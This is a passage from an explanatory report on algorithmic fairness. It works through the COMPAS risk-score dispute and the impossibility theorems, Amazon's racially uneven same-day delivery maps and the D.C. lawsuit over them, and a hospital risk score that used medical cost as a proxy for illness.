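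The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which could explain part of the increase. Albright estimated that judges had already been doing so in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright attributed a rise of 30% to 40% in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. Leniency also increased for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could recognise as low risk without a score.

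Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant commits a crime. Officials can therefore change how many people stay in jail by moving the line between "moderate" and "high", even if the underlying predictions stay the same.

Judges may also follow the advice unevenly. An earlier draft, Albright (2023), found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed them more than others. The abstract of the 2025 version omits this result, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, even a score that treats both races equally could increase racial inequality in bail decisions.

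### Risk scores since the dispute

Courts continued to use risk scores after the controversy. Albright's 2025 paper describes them as prevalent in criminal justice and cites a 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, which found that every state used at least one in some capacity. Many of these scores are much simpler than COMPAS. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 counties have used before trial, adds up points for nine risk factors.

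Researchers still disagree about what kind of system COMPAS is. Albright calls it a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. Rudin and colleagues say it is the product of years of sociological research, not machine learning.

Congress made a risk score part of federal prison policy with the First Step Act of 2018. The Justice Department uses its tool, PATTERN, to help decide which prisoners can use credits from prison programmes to leave early. The department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, reviewed PATTERN in 2021 and found that it ranked prisoners by risk about equally well across racial groups. However, some of its scales for general reoffending overpredicted the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, while some for violent reoffending underpredicted the risk of Black prisoners. PATTERN therefore fell short on calibration,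 the standard that Flores and colleagues had used to defend COMPAS.

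## Why the fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute conflict

ProPublica judged COMPAS by its error rates, while Northpointe judged it by its predictive values. Within a year of the dispute, several teams had shown that these measures conflict for almost any score when the two groups have different base rates.

### The arithmetic of false positives

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) expresses the conflict as one equation, which follows from the four cells of the outcome table. In a group of 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 51%, police rearrest 510. If the score has a false negative rate of 35%, it correctly flags the other 65% of the 510, or about 332 people. If its positive predictive value is 60%, it makes two false flags for every three correct ones, or about 221 in total. These fall on the 490 people who were not rearrested, so the false positive rate is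 45%.

If 1,000 defendants have a base rate of 39% and the other two figures stay the same, the score correctly flags about 254 of the 390 people whom police rearrest and wrongly flags about 169 of the other 610. The false positive rate falls to 28%.

In general, writing p for the base rate, PPV for positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

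| Term | Meaning | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | People rearrested for each person not rearrested | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | False flags for each correct flag | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 − FNR | Share of rearrested people whom the score flags | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| FPR | Product of the three | 45% | 28% |

If the second and third terms are equal in both groups, the false positive rate has to be higher in the group with the higher base rate. A score that never produced a false flag would be an exception, because the second term would be zero and so would both false positive rates, but no one can predict rearrest that well.

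In Broward County the false negative rates differed too, although the equation requires only one of the measures to differ. Both error rates differed because ProPublica applied one cut-off to everyone and a larger share of Black defendants had high scores. As a result, a larger share of the Black defendants who would be rearrested were classed as high-risk, and so were a larger share of those who would not.

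The gap ProPublica found therefore does not prove that Northpointe's score was defective, since any realistic score with equal predictive values would have had unequal error rates. But the gap can still do harm, and Chouldechova calculated how much under a policy in which a flag adds a fixed amount to the penalty. If that amount were 12 months and the error rates were Broward County's, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who did not reoffend.

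Developers can choose which measure to give up. Chouldechova found that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one, while keeping predictive values equal, would mean failing to flag about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. In some cases Chouldechova would rather let the predictive values differ. By the equation, giving Black defendants the same two error rates as white defendants would require a predictive value of about 70% for Black defendants, compared with 59% for white defendants. A court could move towards equal error rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, which would make a flag stronger evidence of future rearrest for them than for white defendants.

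### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score with many levels cannot avoid a problem that arises with yes-or-no flags. They considered scores that give a probability, and set three conditions.

1. Calibration within groups, in a strict form: the rate in each group must also equal the score, such as 70% for people who score 0.7.
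2. Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

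If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If y is 0.6 in both groups, x is about 0.42 in a group with a base rate of 51% and about 0.26 in a group with a base rate of 39%. When y is the same in both groups, x can be the same only if the base rates are equal or if y is 1, in which case x is 0 and the score is always right.

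The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a judge's own estimates of risk. When base rates are equal, scores can meet all three conditions, but they don't always do so. One way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up.

### Ways round the theorem

The theorem rules out exact equality, but a court might accept something close to it. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a minimum for the combined, weighted departures from the three conditions, which equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the score's average error. With a base-rate gap of 0.12, as in Broward, and an assumed average error of 0.4,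 the minimum is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is small, though a real score may not be able to reach it.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models were approximately fair by the conflicting measures, and concludes that the theorems often overstate the practical trade-offs. This is plausible where base rates are close. It is less reassuring when a court uses a cut-off score to flag people, because a modest difference in scores can then lead to a large difference in who goes to jail. In the worked example, a 12-point gap in base rates produced a 17-point gap in false positive rates.

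Another approach is to replace calibration with a weaker condition. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, propose that a group's base rate need only lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. This is compatible with equal error rates, but it gives up most of what makes a score useful to a judge. If a group's base rate is 39%, scores from 10% to 90% would pass even if people who scored 90% were rarely rearrested. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that another weaker condition, which requires average scores to differ between groups by as much as the base rates do, still conflicts with equal error rates.

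Decisions based on a calibrated score can also have equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Reich and Vijaykumar with working out when this is possible. But by Chouldechova's equation, the resulting flags must then have unequal predictive values. The paper itself shows that if base rates are not fixed, because people change their behaviour in response to a decision rule, some rules can achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive values, even when the groups face different costs. That could matter for a published lending rule that borrowers can plan around, but it offers little to defendants in Broward, who cannot see how COMPAS calculates their scores.

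Even a court that cared only about Northpointe's measure could not rely on calibration alone, because a calibrated score can produce flags whose predictive values differ between groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes how to make the most accurate decisions that keep these values equal. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the remaining gap in predictive value is at most twice the largest calibration error.

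### What equal error rates would cost

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) asked what a court would lose by equalising the rates. They assumed that the court wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible while detaining a fixed number of people. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule detains everyone above a single risk threshold, whereas the best rule that equalises false positive rates uses a different threshold for each race.

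They tested this on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward. They used their own risk model, which left out race and predicted arrests for violent crime slightly better than COMPAS. Each rule detained 30% of defendants. The single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table compares three fairer rules with the single threshold. "Low risk" means that the single threshold would have released the person.

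| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A 7% increase means 107 violent crimes instead of 100. The rule also jails more people needlessly, because it detains the same number of people but prevents fewer crimes. Equalising the rates this way would spare some Black defendants by detaining a larger number of harmless white ones.

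Such a rule could also release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect US courts to apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to a rule that classifies people by race this way.

These harms depend on how the comparison is set up. The calculation treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, although jailing a child's only carer does more harm than jailing someone without children. It also holds the number of detainees constant. A court could instead raise the threshold for everyone, which would detain fewer harmless people of both races but release more people who go on to commit crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest raising the threshold, collecting better data and replacing some detention with community supervision.

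### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

If unequal error rates are not unfair in the first place, equalizing them may not justify any sacrifice. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden tests whether they are unfair with a thought experiment. Each of 40 people gets a weighted coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and the people are randomly assigned to two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

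In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, each room gets ten heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

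Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it uses the best possible information and ignores which room a person is in. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to 50-50. Of the 11 statistical criteria Hedden examines, only calibration holds. The example also shows that error rates can differ even when base rates are equal.

Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair, but not that they were fair in Broward. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room number, has a history of oppression and affects people's lives. Hedden also distinguishes a fair prediction from a fair decision, and mentions different thresholds for different groups as a possible remedy. A court could therefore accept the whole argument and still decide against using the same cutoff score to detain everyone.

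Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the label on a coin describes that coin, while a defendant's score depends on what other people did. They argue that judging people by the behaviour of others needs a justification, which may require spreading the harm of mistakes proportionately between groups, but they do not establish which measure of proportion is right. In Hedden's second version of the example, an algorithm predicts something like reoffending, and people again go to rooms at random. Even if that algorithm learned from other people's records, it would be strange to call it unfair to the people in one of the rooms. The difference between rooms and races therefore seems a better objection to applying Hedden's argument to COMPAS than the difference between coins and people.

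Calibration, the criterion that Hedden keeps, is not enough to make a risk score fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. 20% of defendants of each race reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose score is above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, yet the court detains only Black defendants. There is no evidence that anyone designed a risk score this way, but carelessly leaving out useful information could have a similar effect.

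### Who bears the mistakes

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that predictive value is the wrong measure of fairness because it concerns what a court should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the court does. She compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, and treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants. This difference is weak evidence of a greater willingness to risk jailing Black people by mistake, because a single threshold for both groups can produce the same pattern when one group has more high scores.

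Another defence of equal error rates is that, under certain conditions, they are equivalent to nobody preferring, or envying, the other group's treatment, as Patty and Penn (2023) show in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*. In Broward, COMPAS flagged white defendants less often than Black defendants, both among those who went on to reoffend and among those who did not, so Black defendants had reason for envy in both cases.

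Loi and colleagues (2023) propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm from a decision. If what justifies detention is that a person will commit a crime, then all defendants who will not commit one should face the same chance of detention, which means equal false positive rates. If what justifies it is the risk a court can assess beforehand, then defendants with the same risk should get the same treatment, which means a single threshold. A court can apply the second view using only what it can know when it decides. But under a single threshold, some people who would not have committed a crime are still detained, and this happened more often to Black defendants.

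The right fairness measure may also depend on what a flag leads to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends equal false positive rates for detention. It suggests that equal false negative rates may matter more for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to direct help to high-risk people, where a flag can be a benefit. COMPAS can serve either purpose, so the same error rates could be a serious problem in a bail hearing but a minor one in planning treatment.

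Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, and that researchers should measure how automated decisions change people's welfare. Measuring this requires evidence of what judges do with a score, such as the bail data from Kentucky, as well as a table of the score's errors.

### Base rates that depend on arrests

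All the Broward figures count arrests, which may not reflect how many people reoffend. In a hypothetical example, 60% of defendants in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 51% and 39%, about the same as Broward's, even though the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

Because the true base rates are equal in this example, the theorem would not prevent a score from treating the groups equally with respect to actual crime. But ProPublica's measure would be unreliable, because some of the people it counted as false positives would actually be reoffenders who had not been caught. Among people with no new arrest, 18% of the first group and 34% of the second would be uncaught reoffenders.

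Chouldechova calls this a key limitation and cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that the problem is smaller for serious offences, because the racial mix of people arrested for violence is consistent with victims' reports and surveys in which people report their own offences. This supports their estimates, which used arrests for violent crime. It gives less support to Northpointe's defence of the general COMPAS score, which relied on arrests for any new crime, including minor offences for which police have more choice about whom to arrest.

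## Amazon's delivery maps, 2016 to 2026

A delivery boundary can be assessed only by counting who lives inside it, because it makes no predictions about people and so has no false positives or predictive values. In April 2016 Amazon offered same-day delivery in parts of 27 cities to members of Prime, its subscription programme. Brueck reported that the service covered over a million products and was free on orders above $35. Prime cost $99 a year whether or not same-day delivery reached a member's home, and MIT Technology Review (2016) noted that Amazon had presented this flat fee as a form of digital equality.

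### How Bloomberg found the gap

The investigation grew out of a shopping story that Spencer Soper, who covered online retail for Bloomberg, and David Ingold, a graphics artist there, were working on in November 2015. They wanted to work out how many people Amazon's new delivery service could reach. Ingold, who had been a reporter in Chicago, quickly saw that the service did not cover the South Side. The two published the shopping story and then went back for more data, according to Knight Lab.

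Amazon's website let shoppers check only one ZIP code at a time, so the reporters copied the full list from the page's source code. For data on race, they used the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau sample survey with estimates for areas much smaller than most ZIP codes. They used mapping software to calculate how much of each area fell inside Amazon's boundary, then added up the residents of each race for the whole city.

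The survey's estimates for small areas are rough. In one part of Chicago, it estimated 687 Black residents, with a margin of error of 389. Such errors mostly cancel out across a city and are very unlikely to have produced gaps as large as those Bloomberg found.

About 77.6 million Americans lived in the ZIP codes that Amazon served. Ingold and Soper focused on six cities: Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Dallas, New York and Washington. GeekWire reported that Black residents of Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington were about half as likely as white residents to live in a served neighbourhood. That ratio of about 50% is far below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule, although the rule applies to hiring. In New York, Amazon served all of Manhattan, Staten Island and Brooklyn but left out the Bronx and some majority-Black neighbourhoods in Queens.

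Boston's map was the most striking. Amazon offered same-day delivery to the whole city except the three ZIP codes that make up Roxbury, where about 59% of residents were Black and 15% white, according to Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury*. JD Nelson, a Roxbury resident who had been a Prime member for three years, complained that people a 15-minute walk away got the service.

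### Amazon's explanation

Craig Berman, who oversaw Amazon's communications worldwide, said demographics had played no part in the decision, Boston magazine reported. Another spokesman, Scott Stanzel, told GeekWire that the company considered the distance to the nearest warehouse, local demand, the number of Prime members in an area, and whether its carriers could deliver there until 9 pm every day, including Sundays. Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had used race.

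Distance from the warehouse cannot explain why Roxbury was excluded, because Amazon served areas on every side of it, and some of those must be farther from the warehouse. The remaining possible reasons are few members, low demand or a lack of willing carriers. Ingold and Soper could have tested these if they had known where Amazon's members and warehouses were, but the company refused to say when they asked.

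Nobody has shown that Amazon used a machine-learning model to draw the map. The factors it listed were simple enough for a manager to weigh in a spreadsheet. This report includes the case because a decision based on data that didn't include race still divided cities along racial lines.

### A race-blind ranking

In an invented example, a retailer can afford to serve four of a city's six ZIP codes. Each ZIP code has 10,000 residents, all Black or white, and in each one 25% of white residents and 10% of Black residents are members. The retailer ranks the ZIP codes by members per dollar of daily delivery cost.

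| ZIP code | Black residents | Members | Daily cost | Members per dollar | Served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2,350 | $470 | 5.0 | Yes |
| B | 10% | 2,350 | $500 | 4.7 | Yes |
| C | 20% | 2,200 | $500 | 4.4 | Yes |
| D | 20% | 2,200 | $550 | 4.0 | Yes |
| E | 80% | 1,300 | $400 | 3.3 | No |
| F | 90% | 1,150 | $500 | 2.3 | No |

The service reaches 92% of white residents (34,000 of 37,000) and 26% of Black residents (6,000 of 23,000). The ranking does not use race, and anyone could check its arithmetic. ZIP code E, which is a little like Roxbury, is the cheapest of the six to serve but ranks fifth because it has few members. Together, E and F have 2,450 members who pay the full fee, 1,700 of them Black.

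The result depends on segregation as well as on the difference in membership. If the same 23,000 Black residents lived evenly across the city, each ZIP code would have about 1,925 members and the ranking would depend on cost alone. Whichever four ZIP codes ranked highest, the retailer would reach two-thirds of each race. Consumerist's *In 6 Cities, Amazon Same-Day Delivery Available In More White ZIP Codes* (2016) argued that in real cities where Black and white families live apart, almost any kind of data can cluster in one group's ZIP codes, and a company may not notice the pattern until afterwards unless someone looks for it.

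### Old inequality in the inputs

The membership rates in the example are the same kind of proxy as the ZIP code in the earlier lending example. The Map Room's *Amazon, Race, and Same-Day Delivery* accepted that customer locations and driving distances had basically determined the boundaries, but argued that the demographics behind those data were not racially neutral. It said Amazon should have asked why its data looked that way.

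Redlining is one plausible reason. Families who could not get mortgages had less chance to build wealth, and people with less money are less likely to spend $99 on a shipping subscription. According to an opinion piece in HuffPost, businesses had also long stayed away from poor and minority areas. A map based on membership can also reinforce itself, because fewer people will join Prime if they cannot get its fastest deliveries. How much these factors contributed to the 2016 gap is unknown, because measuring it would require membership figures that Amazon did not publish.

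In Amazon's defence, a retailer with no interest in race would probably start a new and expensive service where it had the most paying customers. Bloomberg called the approach logical in terms of cost and efficiency. Stanzel stressed that the service was new and that Amazon was rapidly adding ZIP codes, so the reporters may have seen an early stage of an expansion that would have reached Roxbury anyway.

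This explanation is a good answer to anyone who suspected Amazon of deliberately avoiding Black customers, but a weaker one to a Prime member in Roxbury who paid the same fee as members in neighbouring areas while waiting for the service. If Amazon expands in order of membership, mostly Black areas may come last in city after city. Tito Jackson, a Boston city councillor, told Bloomberg that "you can't allow big data to make you a big dummy".

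### The promise to cover every ZIP code

Residents, city officials and members of Congress objected, and within weeks Amazon agreed to expand same-day delivery. It first promised the service to Roxbury, the South Side of Chicago and the Bronx, then said in May 2016 that it would "very shortly" extend it to every ZIP code in the 27 cities. The Congressional Black Caucus passed that statement to Bloomberg, according to The Verge's *Amazon same day delivery racial bias pledge*. Bloomberg could check whether Amazon followed through because its reporters had written a script that downloaded the list of ZIP codes several times a day and emailed them when it changed.

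So the obstacles to serving these neighbourhoods were not very large, at least compared with the damage from bad publicity. The original ranking could still have been honest, because serving Roxbury may have been possible all along but less profitable than serving somewhere else.

Amazon also promised not to launch the service in any new region until it had a carrier for every ZIP code there. This all-or-nothing rule replaces a ranking and prevents a repeat of the Roxbury map, but it could delay the service for a whole city if carriers are hard to find for one part of it.

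### Counting the worst-served region

A company could instead keep its limited fleet and change what it tries to maximise. *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) starts from the Amazon dispute but studies a slightly different decision, whether to accept each order as it arrives. A neighbourhood can be on the map and still get poor service if the dispatcher keeps turning down its orders.

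In their simulation, about 500 customers place orders between 8 am and 3 pm. The dispatcher must accept or refuse each order immediately, and accepted parcels must arrive within four hours. If the only aim is to deliver as many parcels as possible, the best policy favours customers who live near the depot or near one another, because a van can serve several of them in the time it takes to reach one distant house.

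Chen and colleagues added a second aim, the share of orders accepted in whichever region has the lowest share:

score = (1 − α) × overall service rate + α × lowest regional service rate

The weight α runs from 0, which ignores fairness, to 1, which ignores the total. They chose the lowest rate because a company could meet a target of equal rates across regions by serving nobody.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out decisions over many simulated days and learns which ones lead to a high score. Rewarding every change in the service rates worked badly, because accepting one of the day's first orders can move a region's rate by half while accepting the hundredth hardly moves it. The software therefore learned little from the later part of the day. The researchers switched to a fixed reward for each accepted order, with a bonus if the order came from the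 region that was furthest behind. In a city where one region places 100 orders a day and the other 400, with α at 0.5, accepting an order from the smaller region earns 3 points when that region is behind and 0.5 points when it isn't.

The table compares policies with α at 0 and at 0.5. The two regions differed either in distance from the depot or in number of orders.

| Regions differ in | Vans | Orders served a day, α = 0 | Orders served a day, α = 0.5 | Lowest regional rate, α = 0 | Lowest regional rate, α = 0.5 |
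|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 | 231.8 | 219.6 | 27% | 43% |
| Distance | 5 | 342.9 | 341.1 | 61% | 66% |
| Number of orders | 3 | 248.5 | 233.1 | 5% | 46% |
| Number of orders | 5 | 369.8 | 348.3 | 59% | 66% |

The fairer policy served fewer customers in all four settings, by 0.5% to 6.2%. In the most extreme case, the share of orders delivered in the smaller region rose from almost none to nearly half. That meant roughly 40 more deliveries there and nearly 60 fewer in the busier region, where the share fell from 62% to 47%.

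A simpler rule reduced deliveries much more. When the researchers capped the share of orders that the dispatcher could accept from any region, both regions in that same setting ended up at 28%, and the vans delivered only 140 parcels a day. The learned policy did better because it took likely later orders into account. It also helped people who ordered late. Under the policy that ignored fairness, customers in the disadvantaged region had to order early in the day to have a decent chance of delivery.

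A fairer policy can serve more people in the long run if neglected customers leave. Chen and colleagues simulated a year in which each region's orders rose or fell every month according to how far its service exceeded or missed customers' expectations. If customers expected 70% of orders to go through and a region got 61%, its orders fell by 9% the next month. By the end of the year, the fairer policy was serving more people only when customers expected 70% or more. The researchers made up this rule for how customers react, so the simulation doesn't show that a fairer policy would have served more people in Amazon's case.

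The method also protects regions without considering race. If planners drew one large region that included both Roxbury and its better-served neighbours, average service could look adequate even if Roxbury got none.

### Two ZIP codes in Washington

Washington was one of the four cities where Bloomberg had found a twofold gap, and Amazon's delivery there led to a lawsuit eight years later. In June 2022 Amazon stopped sending its own branded trucks to ZIP codes 20019 and 20020, east of the Anacostia River, and relied on UPS and the US Postal Service instead. Both ZIP codes are majority Black, according to Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024), and NBC Miami reported that they are the second and fourth most populous in the city.

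The effect on delivery was large. These are the figures in the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*:

| Prime packages delivered within two days | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code 20019 | over 72% (both ZIP codes) | 25% |
| ZIP code 20020 | over 72% (both ZIP codes) | 24% |
| Whole District | lower than in 2023 | over 74% |

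Two-day deliveries collapsed in the two ZIP codes while becoming more common across the city, so a citywide problem such as a driver shortage cannot explain the fall. This is stronger evidence of cause than anyone had in 2016, when the reporters could see where the boundary ran but had no record of service before and after a decision.

Amazon's earlier explanation about membership would not have applied here, because the two ZIP codes had nearly 50,000 Prime members, almost half the population, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit*. Those members had ordered more than 4.5 million packages in four years, and the city said they were more likely to depend on Amazon because they had fewer shops nearby.

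Amazon said it had made the change to protect drivers. A source at the company told the Washington Examiner that thieves had carjacked and robbed its drivers in the two wards that contain these ZIP codes (*Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits*, 2024). The newspaper also reported that carjackings in the wards had doubled in 2023, but this was after Amazon's decision, so the increase could be a reason for continuing the exclusion but not for starting it. Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel said the company had offered to work with the attorney general to reduce crime in the area.

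Driver safety is a more serious reason than profit for withholding fast delivery, and a company that ignored armed robberies would also deserve criticism. But choosing delivery areas by crime figures can produce the same boundaries as choosing them by membership figures, even if neither dataset includes race. The vast majority of customers who lost fast delivery had not robbed anyone.

### A case about deception

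The District's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, sued Amazon in December 2024, alleging that it had deceived its customers. The suit did not accuse the company of racial discrimination. Schwalb's office accepted that a business may change its operations to protect employees, but said Amazon had wrongly kept charging members $139 a year, or $14.99 a month, without telling them what had changed. The District's consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead customers or leave out important facts. According to the attorney general, Amazon advertised fast delivery to people even though it knew they often would not get it, and its representatives told those who complained that the delays were "never on purpose".

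Retail Dive reported that Nantel called the claims "categorically false". Amazon also argued that customers could see the expected delivery date at checkout. That is a fair answer for someone deciding whether to order a particular item, but it does not help much with the decision to join Prime, which people make before they see a pattern of slow dates. It also does not explain what the representatives said.

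Suing over deception avoided several legal problems that a discrimination claim would have faced. The main federal disparate impact laws do not cover retail delivery. The public accommodations part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment but not ordinary shops. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 does apply to retailers, because it gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, but a plaintiff has to prove intentional discrimination. If the company had ranked areas by membership or crime, the claim would normally fail unless the plaintiff could show that the company had used the ranking as a cover for race.

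Washington's own Human Rights Act is broader. It covers retail businesses, prohibits some practices because of their effects, and bars discrimination based on where people live as well as on race. Schwalb did not use it in this case. A discrimination claim would have invited a long argument over whether the danger to drivers justified the exclusion. That hardly mattered to the deception claim because, as Justia's *D.C. Sues Amazon for Consumer Protection Violations* explained, Amazon could have had a good reason for the exclusion and still have been obliged to tell its customers the truth about it.

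Amazon ended the exclusion in April 2026. On October 1 it agreed to pay $8.25 million to settle the suit, including $7.25 million for customers, as Brown (2026) reported in *Amazon to Pay $8.25 Million After D.C. Accused Company of Shortchanging Ward*. The other $1 million was a penalty payable to the District. Affected members were to get back nearly half the fees they had paid during the exclusion, according to the attorney general's announcement, which the local blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) reprinted in *DC AG*.

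The settlement requires safeguards so that customers in Washington can make an informed decision about Prime if Amazon excludes a ZIP code again, but it does not forbid such exclusions. A member who knows about an exclusion can cancel and save $139, but will still live in a neighbourhood with slow deliveries and few shops.

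## A health-risk score that used cost to stand for illness

A retailer that ranks neighbourhoods by paying members is counting something it wants, but US hospitals that ranked patients by expected medical bills were using those bills to estimate illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one of the most widely used of these rankings placed Black patients too low.

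The ranking was used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which provide dedicated nurses, extra appointment slots and help with coordinating care. These programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper does not name the product or its maker.

The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending for the coming year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

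### Sicker at the same score

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared each score with the patient's diagnoses, test results and bills in the year it was supposed to predict.

At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, but test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in diabetes alone would correspond to about a 30% difference in death rates.

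The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure is probably higher than any real score could achieve. The simulation swapped patients in only one direction, and it used illnesses that the hospital could not have known about when it calculated the scores. A model that the same team trained to find the sickest patients selected a group that was 26.7% Black.

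The score's disadvantage for Black patients shows up only when equally ill people are compared. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the score originally selected, so it selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. Under the four-fifths rule, that difference would have counted as a sign of disadvantage for white patients.

### Equal illness, unequal bills

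Two invented patients show how this can happen. Both have the same four chronic conditions, but A gets more treatment for them.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Care last year | Specialist visits, planned surgery | Two emergency visits, few check-ups |
| Predicted cost this year | $13,500 | $9,200 |
| Actual cost this year | $13,800 | $9,000 |
| Error | 2% | 2% |
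| Above a cut-off of $12,000? | Yes | No |

A developer who checked this model would compare predicted costs with actual costs and find it equally accurate for both patients. More accurate predictions would not help B, whose bills really are lower.

In the hospital's data, too, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their average costs were still higher, at $8,442 compared with $7,540, because they were sicker, but the difference was smaller than their illnesses would suggest. Among patients with the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so the score was close to calibrated for cost. Calibration was also the main defence of COMPAS, whose makers used rearrest to stand for reoffending.

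Every patient in the study was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get transport or time off work, and that mistrust and discrimination may also contribute. They cite a trial in Oakland in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

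### The case for predicting cost

The manufacturer had good reasons to choose cost. Care for sick people costs more on average, insurers already have the bills, and hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. So even a hospital that cared only about money might do better to predict avoidable costs, which come from emergency visits and hospital stays. The researchers trained three models on the hospital's data, again without race, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. The middle columns show each group's share of the spending or illness in the whole test sample.

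| Model predicts | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

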